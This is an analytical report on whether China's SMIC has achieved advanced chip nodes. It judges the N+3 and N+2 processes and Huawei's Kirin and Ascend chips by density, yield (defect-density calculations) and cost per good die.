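N+3 and N6 have the same gate pitch, but N+3's cells are 5 percent shorter. That difference accounts for SMIC's entire lead in density, since the ratio of cell heights (240/228) and the ratio of densities (113.4/107.7) are both 1.053.

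The lowest layer of wires in SMIC's N+3 process, which makes short connections inside a cell, has a 32.5 nm pitch, 19 percent tighter than on N6. The cell is only 5 percent shorter, however, because SMIC used most of the saving to fit in another wire. An N6 cell is six wire pitches tall (6 × 40 = 240 nm), while an N+3 cell is seven (7 × 32.5 ≈ 228 nm).

The comparison with Intel is even less useful, because Intel's wider wire spacing is partly a result of a technology that SMIC lacks. Intel's 18A process delivers power through the back of the chip, which leaves more room for signal wires on the front, so Intel can space them more widely without giving up density. The process also supports a 32 nm pitch, but the Panther Lake processors use 36 nm because Intel relied heavily on larger, faster cells.

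Ahmad and Wagner's teardown found a 10 percent difference in wire pitch, but it also found N+3 to be 38 percent less dense than 18A's densest cells. TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper* mistakenly reports that the Kirin 9030 Pro has 10 percent higher transistor density than Panther Lake, and takes this as a sign that SMIC is approaching 3nm to 5nm technology.

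Other features favor N+3 in some respects and N6 in others, so a selective comparison could make either process look more advanced. On N+3, SMIC saves space by placing the electrical contact for each gate directly above the working part of the transistor, which TSMC did not do on N6. N+3 also has taller and narrower fins, with a height about 9.5 times their width, compared with 7.8 times on N6. But TSMC offers N6 customers both a compact cell and a larger, faster one, and Ahmad and Wagner found only a compact design in the Kirin 9030.

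The measurements have limits too. Ahmad and Wagner took them from a small number of cross-sections and warn that the fin dimensions are approximate. Their N6 sample was a MediaTek Helio G99, a 29 mm² chip for budget phones. The overall classification is more secure than any single dimension because TechInsights and SemiAnalysis each examined the Kirin 9030 and reached the same classification.

### What performance and power add

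Two processes can have the same density and still differ in how fast their transistors switch and how much power they use. The Kirin 9030 Pro performs about as well as leading Android phones did three years earlier, according to Ahmad and Wagner, and is further behind on efficiency. Its fastest core draws 4.5 watts, while Apple's low-power core does 20 percent more integer work on 1 watt, or more than five times as much work for the same energy.

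TSMC makes Apple's recent chips on much newer processes, so a comparison with them mainly confirms that N+3 is behind the current leaders. Apple's M1, a 2020 chip that TSMC made on N5, is closer in age to the technology in question. The M1's fast core has 57 percent higher integer performance than Huawei's at about the same power.

Part of that advantage comes from the M1 core doing 35 percent more work in each clock cycle, which depends largely on its design. The rest comes from a clock speed about 16 percent higher (1.57/1.35 ≈ 1.16). A better process probably explains some of the higher clock speed, but design affects it too, and these figures aren't enough to separate the two effects.

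The move from N+2 to N+3 also had uneven results. Huawei's smallest core became 45 percent more efficient on integer work than its predecessor in the Kirin 9020, while the middle core became 7 percent less efficient. Neither core could hold its rated top speed in testing, which may reflect limits on heat, power or stability.

None of this directly shows whether N+3 is faster or slower than N6. The Helio G99 is a cheap chip with different cores, so a speed test against an N+3 chip would mostly compare the designs. The performance results support treating N+3 as older technology than N5, but they are a poor basis for an exact year because, like the three-year estimate for the Kirin 9010, they partly measure how good HiSilicon's engineers are.

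### Huawei's stacked chips

In September 2026 Huawei launched the Kirin 9050 Pro in its Mate XT 2 folding phone (TechNode, 2026), and the next month it used the chip in its most expensive Mate 90 models. The processor is made of two stacked dies. Huawei calls the method LogicFolding and says it raised transistor density from 155 to 238 MTr/mm². Caixin Global (2026) said the higher figure matched that of an Intel process. If that figure were comparable with ordinary density figures, SMIC would have doubled its density in less than a year.

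Teardowns of the chip support a different explanation. The analysis group Kurnal Insights photographed both dies and found that each measures 11.13 by 10.84 mm, according to IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026). The video channel Geekerwan had a laboratory cut through the chip. Bùi reports in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* that SMIC appears to have made the computing die on N+3 and the other die, which holds cache memory and input-output circuits, on N+2. Neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed this, but earlier phones had already been sold with chips made on each process.

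Huawei does not claim a new process either. Tingbo He, who runs its semiconductor business, presented the density gain as one achieved "at a fixed device node" in *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems* (2026). The paper also gives the formula behind the figures:

density = 2 / (gate pitch × cell height)

The formula has a 2 because each section of a cell one gate pitch wide can hold a pair of transistors. With Ahmad and Wagner's dimensions for N+3, it gives 2 / (57 nm × 228 nm), or about 154 MTr/mm². This nearly matches Huawei's figure of 155 for the Kirin 9030 Pro, so 155 and 113.4 describe the same cells.

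Huawei's figure is higher because its formula assumes that transistors fill every available position, but real cells also need gaps. The four transistors in a simple two-input gate would fit in two gate pitches, but the gate normally takes up three because it must be separated from its neighbour, so it reaches only two-thirds of the ideal density. The weighted formula that Ahmad and Wagner use allows for such gaps.

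The increase to 238 comes from the second layer. As Ahmad and Wagner explain, Huawei counts the transistors in both layers but divides by the area of the package they occupy, which counts the shared footprint only once. The average for each layer is 119, lower than the single-layer chip's 155. One reason may be that the lower die uses an older process and, by Geekerwan's estimate, loses about 8 percent of its usable area to vertical connections.

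A rough conversion between formulas, using the ratio of 113.4 to 155, reduces the density of the two layers together from 238 to about 174 MTr/mm². Ahmad and Wagner's comparison with N+3 implies about 183 MTr/mm² for the densest cells on Intel's 18A, in a single layer. Huawei's stack needs roughly 241 mm² of silicon, compared with about 140 mm² for the Kirin 9030.

Stacking shortens connections, which saves time and energy, and He reports a 41 percent improvement in the power efficiency of the main processor cores. IT之家 cites an estimate by the research firm Bernstein that the Kirin 9050 Pro reduced Huawei's lag behind Apple in mobile chips from about four years to three. The estimate could be correct for the finished products even though SMIC's most advanced process did not change.

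Under the shipment criterion, the Kirin 9050 Pro counts as another product made with N+3 and N+2. Any date given for its stacked density would have to be compared with the dates of other companies' stacked chips, which are much denser. Ahmad and Wagner calculate that AMD's MI450X, which places a 2nm-class TSMC die on a 3nm-class one, would reach 460.2 MTr/mm² in 2026 by Huawei's method. Huawei's target for 2031 is 295 MTr/mm².

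Even that comparison is imperfect, because AMD generally puts different functions on different layers, such as computing on one and memory on another, while Huawei splits individual processor cores between its two dies. If Huawei was the first to sell a phone chip built this way, there is no earlier TSMC date to measure a gap from.

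## Yield: how many of the chips work

Under the yield criterion, a node counts as achieved only once its defect density is close to what leading foundries reach on a comparable node. This criterion therefore reflects the dies that fail in the factory, which the shipment criterion leaves out.

Most reports on SMIC give a yield, and they rarely give a defect density. The reported yields for its 7nm-class and 5nm-class chips range from 10 to 70 percent, partly because they describe dies of very different sizes. A short formula can correct for die size.

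### From defect density to yield

The average number of fatal flaws per die is the defect density (D0, in fatal flaws per cm²) times the die's area (A). The computing die of Huawei's Ascend 910B covers 6.65 cm², so at a D0 of 0.14 each die has 0.93 fatal flaws on average. Many dies still have none, because the flaws occur at random and several may fall on the same die.

To find the share that escape, imagine dividing the die into n tiny squares. Each has a chance of A·D0/n of containing a flaw, so the chance that all of them are clean is (1 − A·D0/n)ⁿ. As the squares get smaller and n grows, this approaches a simple exponential:

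Y = exp(−A · D0)

Y is the yield. For the Ascend die at a D0 of 0.14, it is exp(−0.93), or 39 percent. The formula can be rearranged as D0 = −ln(Y)/A, so anyone who knows a die's yield and area can estimate the defect density of the process.

Doubling the area of a die squares its yield. A design that yields 80 percent would yield 64 percent at twice the size, while one that yields 20 percent would yield only 4 percent.

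For example, AnandTech's *Early TSMC 5nm Test Chip Yields 80%, HVM Coming in H1 2020* reports an 80 percent yield on a test chip, but calculates that a defect density of 1.271 per cm² would give only 32 percent on a 100 mm² phone processor. The simple formula gives 28 percent. The 32 percent figure matches Murphy's formula, a refinement that allows for defects clustering together, which leaves more dies intact. The choice of formula matters most when yields are low.

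These defect densities are very small for such a long manufacturing process. A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 707 cm², so a D0 of 0.14 means roughly 100 fatal flaws on the whole wafer. *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* (Patel, Ahmad and Xie, 2023) counts more than 60 lithography layers in SMIC's 7nm process. Even if every fatal flaw came from those layers, each layer would average fewer than two per wafer.

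### Reported yields for SMIC's 7nm-class chips

All the yield figures for SMIC come from analysts or unnamed sources. One of the earliest is from 2023, before Huawei's Mate 60 Pro went on sale. Donnie Teng, an analyst at Nomura Securities, put the yield of SMIC's 7nm process at about 50 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's Breakthrough 7nm Chips Projected at 50% Yield*. Teng gave no die size, but warned that an available chip is not necessarily commercially ready.

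In February 2025 the Financial Times reported a yield of nearly 40 percent for Huawei's latest AI chips, up from 20 percent a year earlier. According to TrendForce's *China Advances in AI Chips* (2025), Huawei was aiming for 60 percent, in line with the industry standard for similar chips.

Taken at face value, SMIC's yield fell from 50 percent in 2023 to 40 percent in 2025. But the later figure is for a very large die. If 40 percent of the 665 mm² Ascend dies worked, then:

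D0 = −ln(0.40) / 6.65 ≈ 0.14 per cm²

At that defect density, a 107 mm² phone processor such as the Kirin 9000S would yield exp(−1.07 × 0.14), or about 86 percent.

Now suppose Teng's 50 percent referred to a phone processor of that size, since Huawei was preparing one at the time:

D0 = −ln(0.50) / 1.07 ≈ 0.65 per cm²

The same process would yield exp(−6.65 × 0.65), or about 1 percent, on the Ascend die. A wafer holds about 80 of these dies, so SMIC would get roughly one good die per wafer. Murphy's formula gives a higher estimate of about 5 percent, which is still very low.

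A process that yields 40 percent on the Ascend die is therefore far better than one that yields 50 percent on a phone chip. If Teng meant a die as large as the Ascend's, a 50 percent yield would imply a D0 of about 0.10, less than a sixth of the phone-chip estimate.

In late 2024, Reuters reported that Huawei planned to mass-produce the Ascend 910C in early 2025 despite a yield of 20 percent. Trivium China's *Huawei plans to push Ascend 910C into mass production in 2025* (2024) contrasts this with a reported 50 percent for the older 910B.

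The table converts each report into a defect density and then into the yields the same process would give on both dies. It assumes the Ascend figures refer to single computing dies.

| Chip and date of report | Reported figure | D0 (per cm²) | Yield on a 107 mm² phone chip | Yield on a 665 mm² AI die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC 7nm, 2023, if a phone chip | 50% | 0.65 | 50% | 1% |
| SMIC 7nm, 2023, if an AI die | 50% | 0.10 | 89% | 50% |
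| SMIC N+2, September 2023 | D0 of 0.14 | 0.14 | 86% | 39% |
| Ascend 910C, November 2024 | 20% | 0.24 | 77% | 20% |
| Ascend 910B, November 2024 | 50% | 0.10 | 89% | 50% |
| Ascend, February 2025 | Nearly 40% | 0.14 | 86% | 40% |
| Ascend, Huawei's target | 60% | 0.08 | 92% | 60% |

Every report except the one in the first row implies a yield of at least 77 percent on a phone chip. If those reports are roughly right, SMIC's 7nm process works well for phone chips and much less well for large AI dies.

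This may also explain why SemiAnalysis seems to have changed its mind about SMIC's yield. Patel, Ahmad and Xie described it as good in September 2023, when the product in question was a phone chip. Two years later, in their report on Ascend production, Patel and colleagues called yields on SMIC's 7nm-class processes poor, partly because large dies are inherently hard to make. Both judgements are compatible with a D0 of 0.14.

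### Clues from the phones

The third row of the table comes from Patel, Ahmad and Xie, who had heard from sources in China that N+2's defect density was about 0.14. They put TSMC's N5 and N6 at about half that. Patel repeated the ratio a few days later in *Huawei, SMIC, and Future of Export Controls*, a conversation with Zhang and Schneider (2023), but called it hearsay.

Patel also cited TechInsights' images of the Kirin 9000S, in which the fins and metal lines looked straight and clean. A process with poor yield often produces wavy ones. He added that benchmark results posted online suggested that different Mate 60 Pro phones performed similarly.

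A die with no fatal flaw may still run too slowly or use too much power. The share of dies that meet the targets for speed and power is the parametric yield, and Patel told Zhang and Schneider that most yield losses in the industry are parametric. A company with too few good dies can relax its targets, but then the phones it sells will vary more. Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Gen 1, made on a Samsung process with a poor yield, varied by up to 10 percent between phones.

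This evidence is weak. The images show a few transistors on a chip that had already passed its tests, so they can't show whether a stray particle ruined the die next to it. Similar performance between phones could mean that most dies met the targets, or that Huawei set strict targets and threw away the many dies that missed them. Patel, Ahmad and Xie acknowledged that nobody had rigorously tested a large number of phones, and that parametric yield remained unknown.

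They had better reason to reject a claim that the yield was only 10 percent. On a chip the size of the Kirin 9000S, that yield implies a D0 of about 2.2. At that density, SMIC would get about 60 working phone processors from a wafer and almost never a working Ascend die. No other report implies a defect density anywhere near that high, although the sale of the phone does not disprove the claim.

### Comparison with TSMC's 7nm process

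*'Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm'* (Cutress, 2020) reports that TSMC's published defect density for N7 had reached 0.09 per cm² only three quarters after volume production began. N7 is a suitable comparison for SMIC's N+2 because neither uses EUV.

At a D0 of 0.09, the formula gives a yield of 91 percent for a 107 mm² phone chip and 55 percent for a 665 mm² Ascend die. Even TSMC would have had to reject almost half of the Ascend dies if it accepted only perfect ones. Huawei's 60 percent target implies a D0 slightly below 0.08, which is better than TSMC's early figure for N7 but close to the 0.07 that Patel, Ahmad and Xie give for N5 and N6. The target therefore makes sense as an industry standard for a die of this size.

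The Financial Times also reported in February 2024 that SMIC's yield was less than a third of TSMC's. This ratio is hard to interpret without a die size. If TSMC's D0 was 0.07, its yield would be about 93 percent on the phone chip and 63 percent on the Ascend die, and a third of these is 31 and 21 percent. SMIC's D0 was therefore above 1.1 if the report was about phone chips, but at least about 0.24 if it was about Ascend dies. The second reading seems more likely because the newspaper later gave a yield of 20 percent for Ascend chips at about that time.

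If the 40 percent figure from February 2025 is right, SMIC's defect density was then about one and a half times TSMC's early figure for N7 and about twice the level reported for N5 and N6. N+2 had already been in phones for six quarters by then, while N7 had been in volume production for only three quarters at the time of its early figure.

Comparing processes at similar ages is standard practice. In 2025, for example, TSMC announced that N2 had a lower defect density than N3, N5 and N7 had at the same stage of development, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density*. TSMC's *Excellent power, performance and area benefit, proven process maturity* describes N7 as having set the company's record for reducing defect density, so a foundry could do worse than N7 and still be doing well.

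Whether SMIC meets the yield criterion depends partly on how close its yield has to be to TSMC's. For phone chips the difference is small (86 percent for SMIC against 91 for TSMC), and it would be reasonable to say that N+2 had met the criterion by early 2025. The case is weaker for the largest AI dies, where yields of 40 percent against 55 mean that TSMC would get more than a third more good dies from each wafer.

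Using one defect density for every product is also a simplification. WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC Talks 7nm, 5nm, Yield, And Next-Gen 5G And HPC Packaging* reports that TSMC had begun publishing separate figures for mobile chips and for high-performance dies of 250 mm² or more. If TSMC's figure of 0.09 came mainly from mobile chips, the 55 percent estimate for an Ascend die could be several percentage points too high or too low.

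### Why the reports disagree

The simplest explanation for the changing figures is that SMIC's process improved. If Teng's 50 percent was for a phone chip, the reports suggest that D0 fell from 0.65 in 2023 to 0.24 in early 2024 and 0.14 in early 2025. Foundries often improve that quickly. D0 for TSMC's N5 fell from the 1.271 in AnandTech's early example to between 0.10 and 0.11 in August 2020, Cutress reports.

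That account doesn't fit the 0.14 reported in September 2023. A process that good would have yielded 39 percent on Ascend dies, about twice what the Financial Times reported for early 2024. Both reports could be right only if about half of the Ascend dies without a fatal flaw were too slow or used too much power.

Two reports from the same month gave yields of 50 percent for the Ascend 910B and 20 percent for the 910C. Improvement over time cannot explain this difference. Zafar writes in *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* that the 910C consists of two 910B dies. A single process should therefore yield about the same share of good dies for both products.

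Packaging may account for the difference. Manufacturers usually test dies before joining them and discard the bad ones, so packaging would have to ruin 60 percent of packages to bring the yield down from 50 percent to 20. That is a very high loss, though perhaps not impossible in early trials, and the Financial Times reported that Huawei produced no 910Cs in 2024. If a manufacturer instead joined two untested dies that each had a 50 percent chance of working, both would work in only 25 percent of packages, and the final yield would fall to 20 percent if packaging ruined one package in five.

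Packaging losses could also make SMIC's wafer yield seem lower than it is. Suppose the 40 percent figure from February 2025 was the share of dies that were good multiplied by the share of good dies that ended up in working packages. If packaging succeeded 80 percent of the time, wafer yield would be 50 percent, and D0 would be about 0.10 instead of 0.14. Patel and colleagues assumed that both wafer and packaging yields for Ascend chips were below those of leading companies, so some packaging loss is likely.

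Huawei can also sell dies with faulty parts switched off, as Intel seems to have done with its first 10nm laptop processor. This suits AI chips because they contain many copies of the same computing core. Suppose these cores cover half of the Ascend die and Huawei accepts up to one flaw in them. At a D0 of 0.24, 20 percent of dies would be perfect, but 36 percent would be good enough to sell. A change in what Huawei counted as a working chip could therefore account for almost all of the reported doubling in yield.

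That would mean SMIC's process is worse than the reported yield suggests, whereas packaging and parametric losses would mean it is better. None of the reports gives enough detail to tell which effect is larger.

Finally, some of the Ascend dies came from TSMC, which may have affected the reported average. If half the wafers came from SMIC and yielded 20 percent, and half came from TSMC and yielded 55 percent, the average would be about 38 percent. Mixing could explain the rise from 20 to 40 percent only if TSMC's share of the wafers grew over the year. It could also help explain the 50 percent figure for the 910B, which is close to the yield expected from TSMC alone. But the reports describe these chips as made by SMIC, and there is no direct evidence that their sources combined dies from the two companies.

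Taken literally, the reports also imply a fast improvement, with the 910C's yield rising from 20 percent in November 2024 to nearly 40 percent in February 2025. Tsai and Li, in *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*, date the 20 percent figure to September, which would allow five months instead of three. That is still fast for a process already in use for more than a year. An old number or a different way of counting seems at least as likely an explanation as a sudden improvement.

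### N+3 and the newest forecasts

Estimates for SMIC's N+3 process are fewer and conflict even more. In 2025, before anyone had identified an N+3 chip in a product, a Weibo account called Fixed Focus Digital claimed that SMIC's 5nm yield was between 60 and 70 percent. According to Sohail's *SMIC’s Current 5nm Yields Rumored To Be In The 60-70 Percent Range*, another leaker, Jukanlosreve, cited a source in China who believed the account had made up the figure.

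TechInsights was more pessimistic after examining the Kirin 9030. In *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026), it accepts that SMIC can make a production-quality phone chip on N+3, but expects low yields on the much larger dies in data-centre AI chips because the process is new and relies on DUV. In a note on the Chinese AI chip designer Cambricon, TrendForce likewise ranked the older N+2 best among Chinese processes for stability and yield.

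The teardown by Ahmad and Wagner gives some physical reasons to expect a higher defect density on N+3 than on TSMC's N6, though they aren't enough to work out how much higher. The trenches for N+3's finest wires narrow towards the bottom more than those in the layers above, mainly because they are so tightly spaced. N+3's fins are tall and thin, which can reduce yield if a foundry makes them too tall and thin, and the extra patterning steps are another source of flaws.

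In a Goldman Sachs model, SMIC's advanced-node yield rises from 23 percent in 2026 to 50 percent in 2030, according to UDLAP Observatorio Global's *China’s advanced chip supply to surge by 2035 despite equipment bottlenecks*. The model and the Weibo rumour could both be about the same process, although they seem to contradict each other. If the 23 percent refers to a 400 mm² AI die, it implies a D0 of 0.37, and a 140 mm² phone chip like the Kirin 9030 would then yield 60 percent. Neither the model nor the rumour includes a die size, however, so the match may be a coincidence.

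If Goldman's figure is instead for a chip the size of the Kirin 9030, D0 is about 1.05 and between 1 and 2 percent of 400 mm² dies would work. SMIC could then hardly make AI chips on N+3.

Morgan Stanley's forecasts have varied too. In 2025 the bank expected a 30 percent yield on the 910B by the end of that year, less than the Financial Times had reported in February, and 70 percent by 2027. Zafar took these numbers from an excerpt of the bank's report posted on social media. On a 665 mm² die, a 70 percent yield implies a defect density (D0) of about 0.05 per cm². To reach that yield, SMIC would have to beat TSMC's published figure for N7 by a wide margin, or sell many dies with faulty parts switched off.

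In a newer forecast of Chinese AI chip production up to 2030, which Index.vn had reported by April 2026, Morgan Stanley expects yield to improve to only around 50 percent. The bank may have become more cautious, or it may have changed which chips it was counting. A 50 percent yield would mean a D0 of 0.10 for 665 mm² dies or 0.17 for 400 mm² dies, so under this forecast SMIC would not necessarily match TSMC's N7 even by the end of the decade.

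### Smaller dies in the Ascend 950

Huawei can also improve its yield without SMIC's help by designing smaller dies. Epoch AI reports that the 910C has two computing dies of about 665 mm² each, while its successor, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400 mm² each. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably chose smaller dies to improve yield, since it would depend much more on SMIC for the new chip.

A wafer holds about 143 dies of 400 mm² by the usual formula, compared with 80 of 665 mm². A larger share of the smaller dies also work. The next table shows the combined effect at several of the defect densities above.

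| D0 (per cm²) | Yield at 665 mm² | Good dies per wafer | Yield at 400 mm² | Good dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 55% | 44 | 70% | 100 |
| 0.14 | 40% | 32 | 58% | 82 |
| 0.24 | 20% | 16 | 38% | 54 |
| 0.65 | 1% | 1 | 7% | 11 |

At a D0 of 0.14, a wafer gives enough good dies for 41 two-die chips instead of 16. Each die is smaller and can do less, so the number of chips exaggerates the benefit. The area of working silicon per wafer rises by about 54 percent at that D0 and roughly doubles at a D0 of 0.24. Smaller dies therefore help SMIC more than they would help TSMC.

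The gain depends on testing the dies before packaging. Two untested 400 mm² dies are as likely to both work as one 800 mm² die is to work, because exp(−4 × D0) multiplied by itself is exp(−8 × D0). Testing lets Huawei throw away a bad 400 mm² die without losing the good one it would have been paired with.

Yield may not explain the whole reduction in size. Epoch AI believes Huawei moved from N+2 to N+3 for the 950, and N+3's higher density alone would shrink a 665 mm² design to about 545 mm². Huawei may also have moved some functions to other dies, since a purported image of one version of the 950 appears to show separate input-output dies beside the computing dies.

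The change of process also means that the 950 does not necessarily have a higher yield than the 910C. If N+2 has a D0 of 0.14 and N+3 has one of 0.24, the old die would yield 40 percent and the new one 38 percent. Huawei would then have used the smaller die to offset the higher defect density of N+3, on which a 665 mm² die would have yielded only 20 percent.

It may be difficult to keep the dies small. Huawei plans to quadruple performance between the Ascend 950 and the Ascend 970, due in 2028, but Epoch AI expects the move to N+4 to increase transistor density by only about 20 percent. Most of the performance gain would have to come from larger dies or more dies in each package. Larger dies would lower wafer yield again, and more dies would give each package more ways to fail. Ahmad and Wagner also expect N+4 to have less margin for error than N+3, because SMIC would probably need quadruple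 patterning on more layers.

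## Cost: economical for whom

A process with a good yield may still be too expensive to use. Under the cost criterion, a node counts as achieved once a foundry can make working chips at a cost that a stated buyer will cover without subsidy. The basic formula is:

cost per good die = wafer cost / (dies per wafer × yield)

A wafer costs the same to process however many of its dies work, so the cost of the whole wafer is spread over the good dies. The formula gives SMIC's cost per good die if the wafer cost is what SMIC spends, or Huawei's if it is the price SMIC charges. Most public figures are prices, which may be well above or below what SMIC spends.

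### How multi-patterning raises the cost of a wafer

Each extra exposure needs its own mask and another pass through a lithography machine. If a wafer needs 60 passes, roughly the number of lithography layers in SMIC's 7nm process, and a newer process adds 12, the same machines finish a sixth fewer wafers and the machine cost per wafer rises by 20 percent.

Self-aligned patterning avoids some of these exposures, but cutting the lines into separate wires requires more. According to an article on SemiWiki, a chip-industry website, a DUV process at a pitch of 40 nm needs at least one exposure for the lines and one for the cuts. Below about 38 nm, the cuts will probably need two masks, because neighbouring cuts on the same line can be too close together for one. By that rule, the wires on SMIC's N+3, which have a pitch of 32.5 nm, need at least three exposures. For 5nm, the article cites Chinese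 research into using six masks on a single layer.

The next wiring layer up is also harder to make on N+3 than on TSMC's N6. Ahmad and Wagner measured its pitch at 38 nm on N+3, compared with 57 nm on N6. They conclude that N+3 does not match N6 on cost. Their teardown supports that conclusion but can't show how large the cost gap is, because a cross-section reveals the likely manufacturing steps and not what SMIC paid for them.

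Estimates of the extra cost differ widely. In February 2024, Asia Times reported that chip engineers thought 5nm chips made with DUV could cost several times as much as those made with EUV. It also cited Burn Lin, a former TSMC vice president, who expected the cost to be very high.

The SemiWiki article argues that DUV patterning itself is cheaper than many people assume. Based on 2021 industry estimates, it finds that printing and etching a layer twice with DUV costs much less than one EUV exposure, and doing so four times costs less than two EUV exposures. Two DUV rounds use half as much energy as one EUV exposure, and four use just under 85 percent as much.

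These claims are partly compatible. The SemiWiki comparison covers the cost of patterning but leaves out the dies that misaligned patterns ruin and the output a factory loses when each wafer takes longer. If the comparison is right, those losses would have to account for much of the extra cost of 5nm chips made with DUV. The result also depends on how many DUV steps replace each EUV exposure. Using six masks for one layer would be much less economical than using two.

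If SMIC's 7nm process is more expensive than TSMC's, a likely reason is SMIC's smaller output, which leaves fewer wafers over which to spread the cost of developing the process. The lack of EUV does not explain the difference, since TSMC also made its original N7 without it.

### SMIC's reported price premium

The best-known figure for SMIC's prices comes from a February 2024 Financial Times report, which put them 40 to 50 percent above TSMC's for 7nm and 5nm products on similar nodes. Tom's Hardware's *China chipmaker SMIC on track to produce sanctions-busting 5nm processors for Huawei* attributes the claim to three people connected to Chinese chip designers. At the time, nobody had found an SMIC chip more advanced than N+2 in a product, so the 5nm figure was probably a quote for future orders.

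Foundries usually charge by the wafer, but "products" could also mean working chips. TrendForce's *SMIC Reported to Complete 5nm Chips by 2025* (2025) relays a later version of the claim, in which SMIC's 5nm wafers cost up to 50 percent more than TSMC's. Whether the premium is per wafer or per working chip matters because the Financial Times also put SMIC's 7nm yield at less than a third of TSMC's. The table uses a premium of 45 percent and a yield of exactly one third of TSMC's.

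| If the premium applies to | SMIC's price per wafer, relative to TSMC's | Buyer's cost per good chip, relative to TSMC's |
|---|---|---|
| Each wafer | 1.45 times | About 4.4 times |
| Each working chip | 0.48 times | About 1.5 times |

If the 45 percent premium is per wafer, the buyer gets a third as many good chips from each wafer, so each good chip costs 1.45 × 3, or about 4.4 times as much as one from TSMC. If the premium is per working chip, SMIC bears the cost of the failures. Its revenue per wafer would be less than half of TSMC's, and it would lose money unless it could make each wafer for less than half of TSMC's price.

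The per-wafer reading is closer to normal practice, but the factor of 4.4 does not fit every chip, because the yield ratio probably describes large AI dies. At the phone-chip yields estimated earlier, 86 percent at SMIC and 91 percent at TSMC, a good chip costs about 1.5 times as much at SMIC under either reading.

A price premium can also differ from a cost premium. SMIC could charge more than its costs require because Huawei can't turn to TSMC, or it could charge less than its costs if the government wanted Huawei to have the chips.

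### A worked example

This example assumes that a 7nm-class wafer costs $10,000 from TSMC and $14,500 from SMIC, prices chosen to give a 45 percent premium. It also assumes that TSMC's yield on a 665 mm² AI die is 60 percent, while SMIC's is either 40 or 20 percent. The defect densities implied by those yields are then used to calculate yields for a phone chip, the 107 mm² Kirin 9000S.

| Die and foundry | Yield | Good dies per wafer | Cost per good die |
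|---|---|---|---|
| AI die, TSMC | 60% | 48 | $208 |
| AI die, SMIC | 40% | 32 | $453 |
| AI die, SMIC | 20% | 16 | $906 |
| Phone chip, TSMC | 92% | 548 | $18 |
| Phone chip, SMIC | 86% | 513 | $28 |
| Phone chip, SMIC | 77% | 459 | $32 |

At SMIC's better yield, its AI die costs about 2.2 times as much as TSMC's, and its phone chip about 1.6 times as much. If SMIC's process gets worse, the cost of the AI die doubles, while the cost of the phone chip rises by only about $3. Phone chips are therefore much safer for a foundry that is still improving its yield.

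These differences are smaller as a share of the finished product's price. Assume that a phone sells for $900 and an AI accelerator with two computing dies sells for $15,000. Using SMIC instead of TSMC adds about $10 to the cost of the phone, or 1 percent of its price, and about $490 to the cost of the accelerator, or 3 percent. Even at a 20 percent yield, the two dies together cost about $1,800, or 12 percent of the accelerator's price.

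The rest of the price has to cover memory, packaging, testing, design and other costs, so this does not show that either product is profitable. But it suggests that a company selling expensive devices can tolerate chip costs that would ruin a foundry competing for ordinary customers.

### Three meanings of "economical"

People who call SMIC's advanced chips uneconomical may mean that SMIC could not win customers who were free to choose TSMC. By this standard, economical means competitive at world prices, and SMIC fails on both dies in the example. Even with a perfect yield, its phone chip would cost about $24 ($14,500 divided by 596 dies), compared with TSMC's $18. To compete, SMIC would have to make its wafers cheaper as well as improve its yield.

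Others mean that SMIC and its customers can make a profit in a protected home market. Huawei can choose only among chips it can legally buy, and there may be none as good as SMIC's. Huawei's own customers may likewise be unable to buy foreign AI chips as good as Huawei's. SMIC and Huawei could then both make a profit even with costs well above TSMC's, and SMIC's process would meet the cost criterion if Huawei is the stated buyer.

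In its weakest sense, "economical" means that the Chinese state can afford to cover the losses. TechInsights' *China’s SMIC Plays 7 nm Card* suggested that China could ignore the profit motive if it wanted the chips for self-sufficiency and national security. Commentators cited by Asia Times thought SMIC's 5nm plans were more likely a political project than a commercial one. Douglas Fuller, an expert on China's chip industry, told the Financial Times that the plan might happen "if money is no object".

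In the example, each AI die costs $245 more from SMIC than from TSMC, so subsidizing the difference on a million dies would cost $245 million. That is about half of the $473 million in government funding that SMIC's *2025 Annual Report* records for the whole company. A government could easily sustain this subsidy, but a process that depends on it does not meet the cost criterion.

### Whether a profit requires a 90 percent yield

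Tsai and Li cite a February 2025 Financial Times report that Huawei's Ascend production line had become profitable for the first time, with a yield of nearly 40 percent. One rule of thumb is that a chip process needs more than twice that yield, around 90 percent, to be profitable.

The rule cannot apply to every die size. A 90 percent yield on a 665 mm² die requires a defect density of about 0.016 per cm², less than a fifth of the 0.09 that TSMC published for N7. If profit always required 90 percent, no foundry could make money on such large dies. The rule is more reasonable for phone chips, which can reach 90 percent yield at a defect density of 0.09.

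The yield needed to break even also depends on what a good die is worth:

break-even yield = wafer cost / (dies per wafer × value of a good die)

At $14,500 per wafer, Huawei would break even at a 40 percent yield if it could afford $453 for each Ascend die. To match TSMC's assumed cost of $208 per die, it would need a yield of 87 percent. So the right threshold for economical production could be near 90 percent for a company competing at world prices and 40 percent in a protected market.

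The report about Ascend is still weak evidence because it does not make clear whether Huawei or SMIC made the profit. If SMIC charges by the wafer, a better yield mainly benefits Huawei, and SMIC's own line could have become profitable earlier or not at all.

Higher yield may not have been the only cause of the profit. In the example, raising yield from 20 to 40 percent saves about $900 on a two-die accelerator, or 6 percent of the assumed price. That could turn a small loss into a profit, but so could higher output. Tsai and Li report that Huawei planned to make 400,000 Ascend chips in 2025, twice as many as in 2024, which would spread fixed costs over more chips. Huawei also had a large stock of dies from TSMC, which may have been cheaper than SMIC's. Tsai and Li do not say whether the profit included subsidies.

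### What SMIC's accounts show

SMIC's profits rose quickly in 2026. The state-run Global Times' *Chinese chip giant SMIC's Q2 net profit jumps nearly 262%* (2026) reports a second-quarter profit of $479 million. Third-quarter profit was $428 million, up 123 percent from a year earlier. Judging by the accounts, most of these gains came from sources other than 7nm-class chips, so they are not good evidence that SMIC's advanced processes are profitable.

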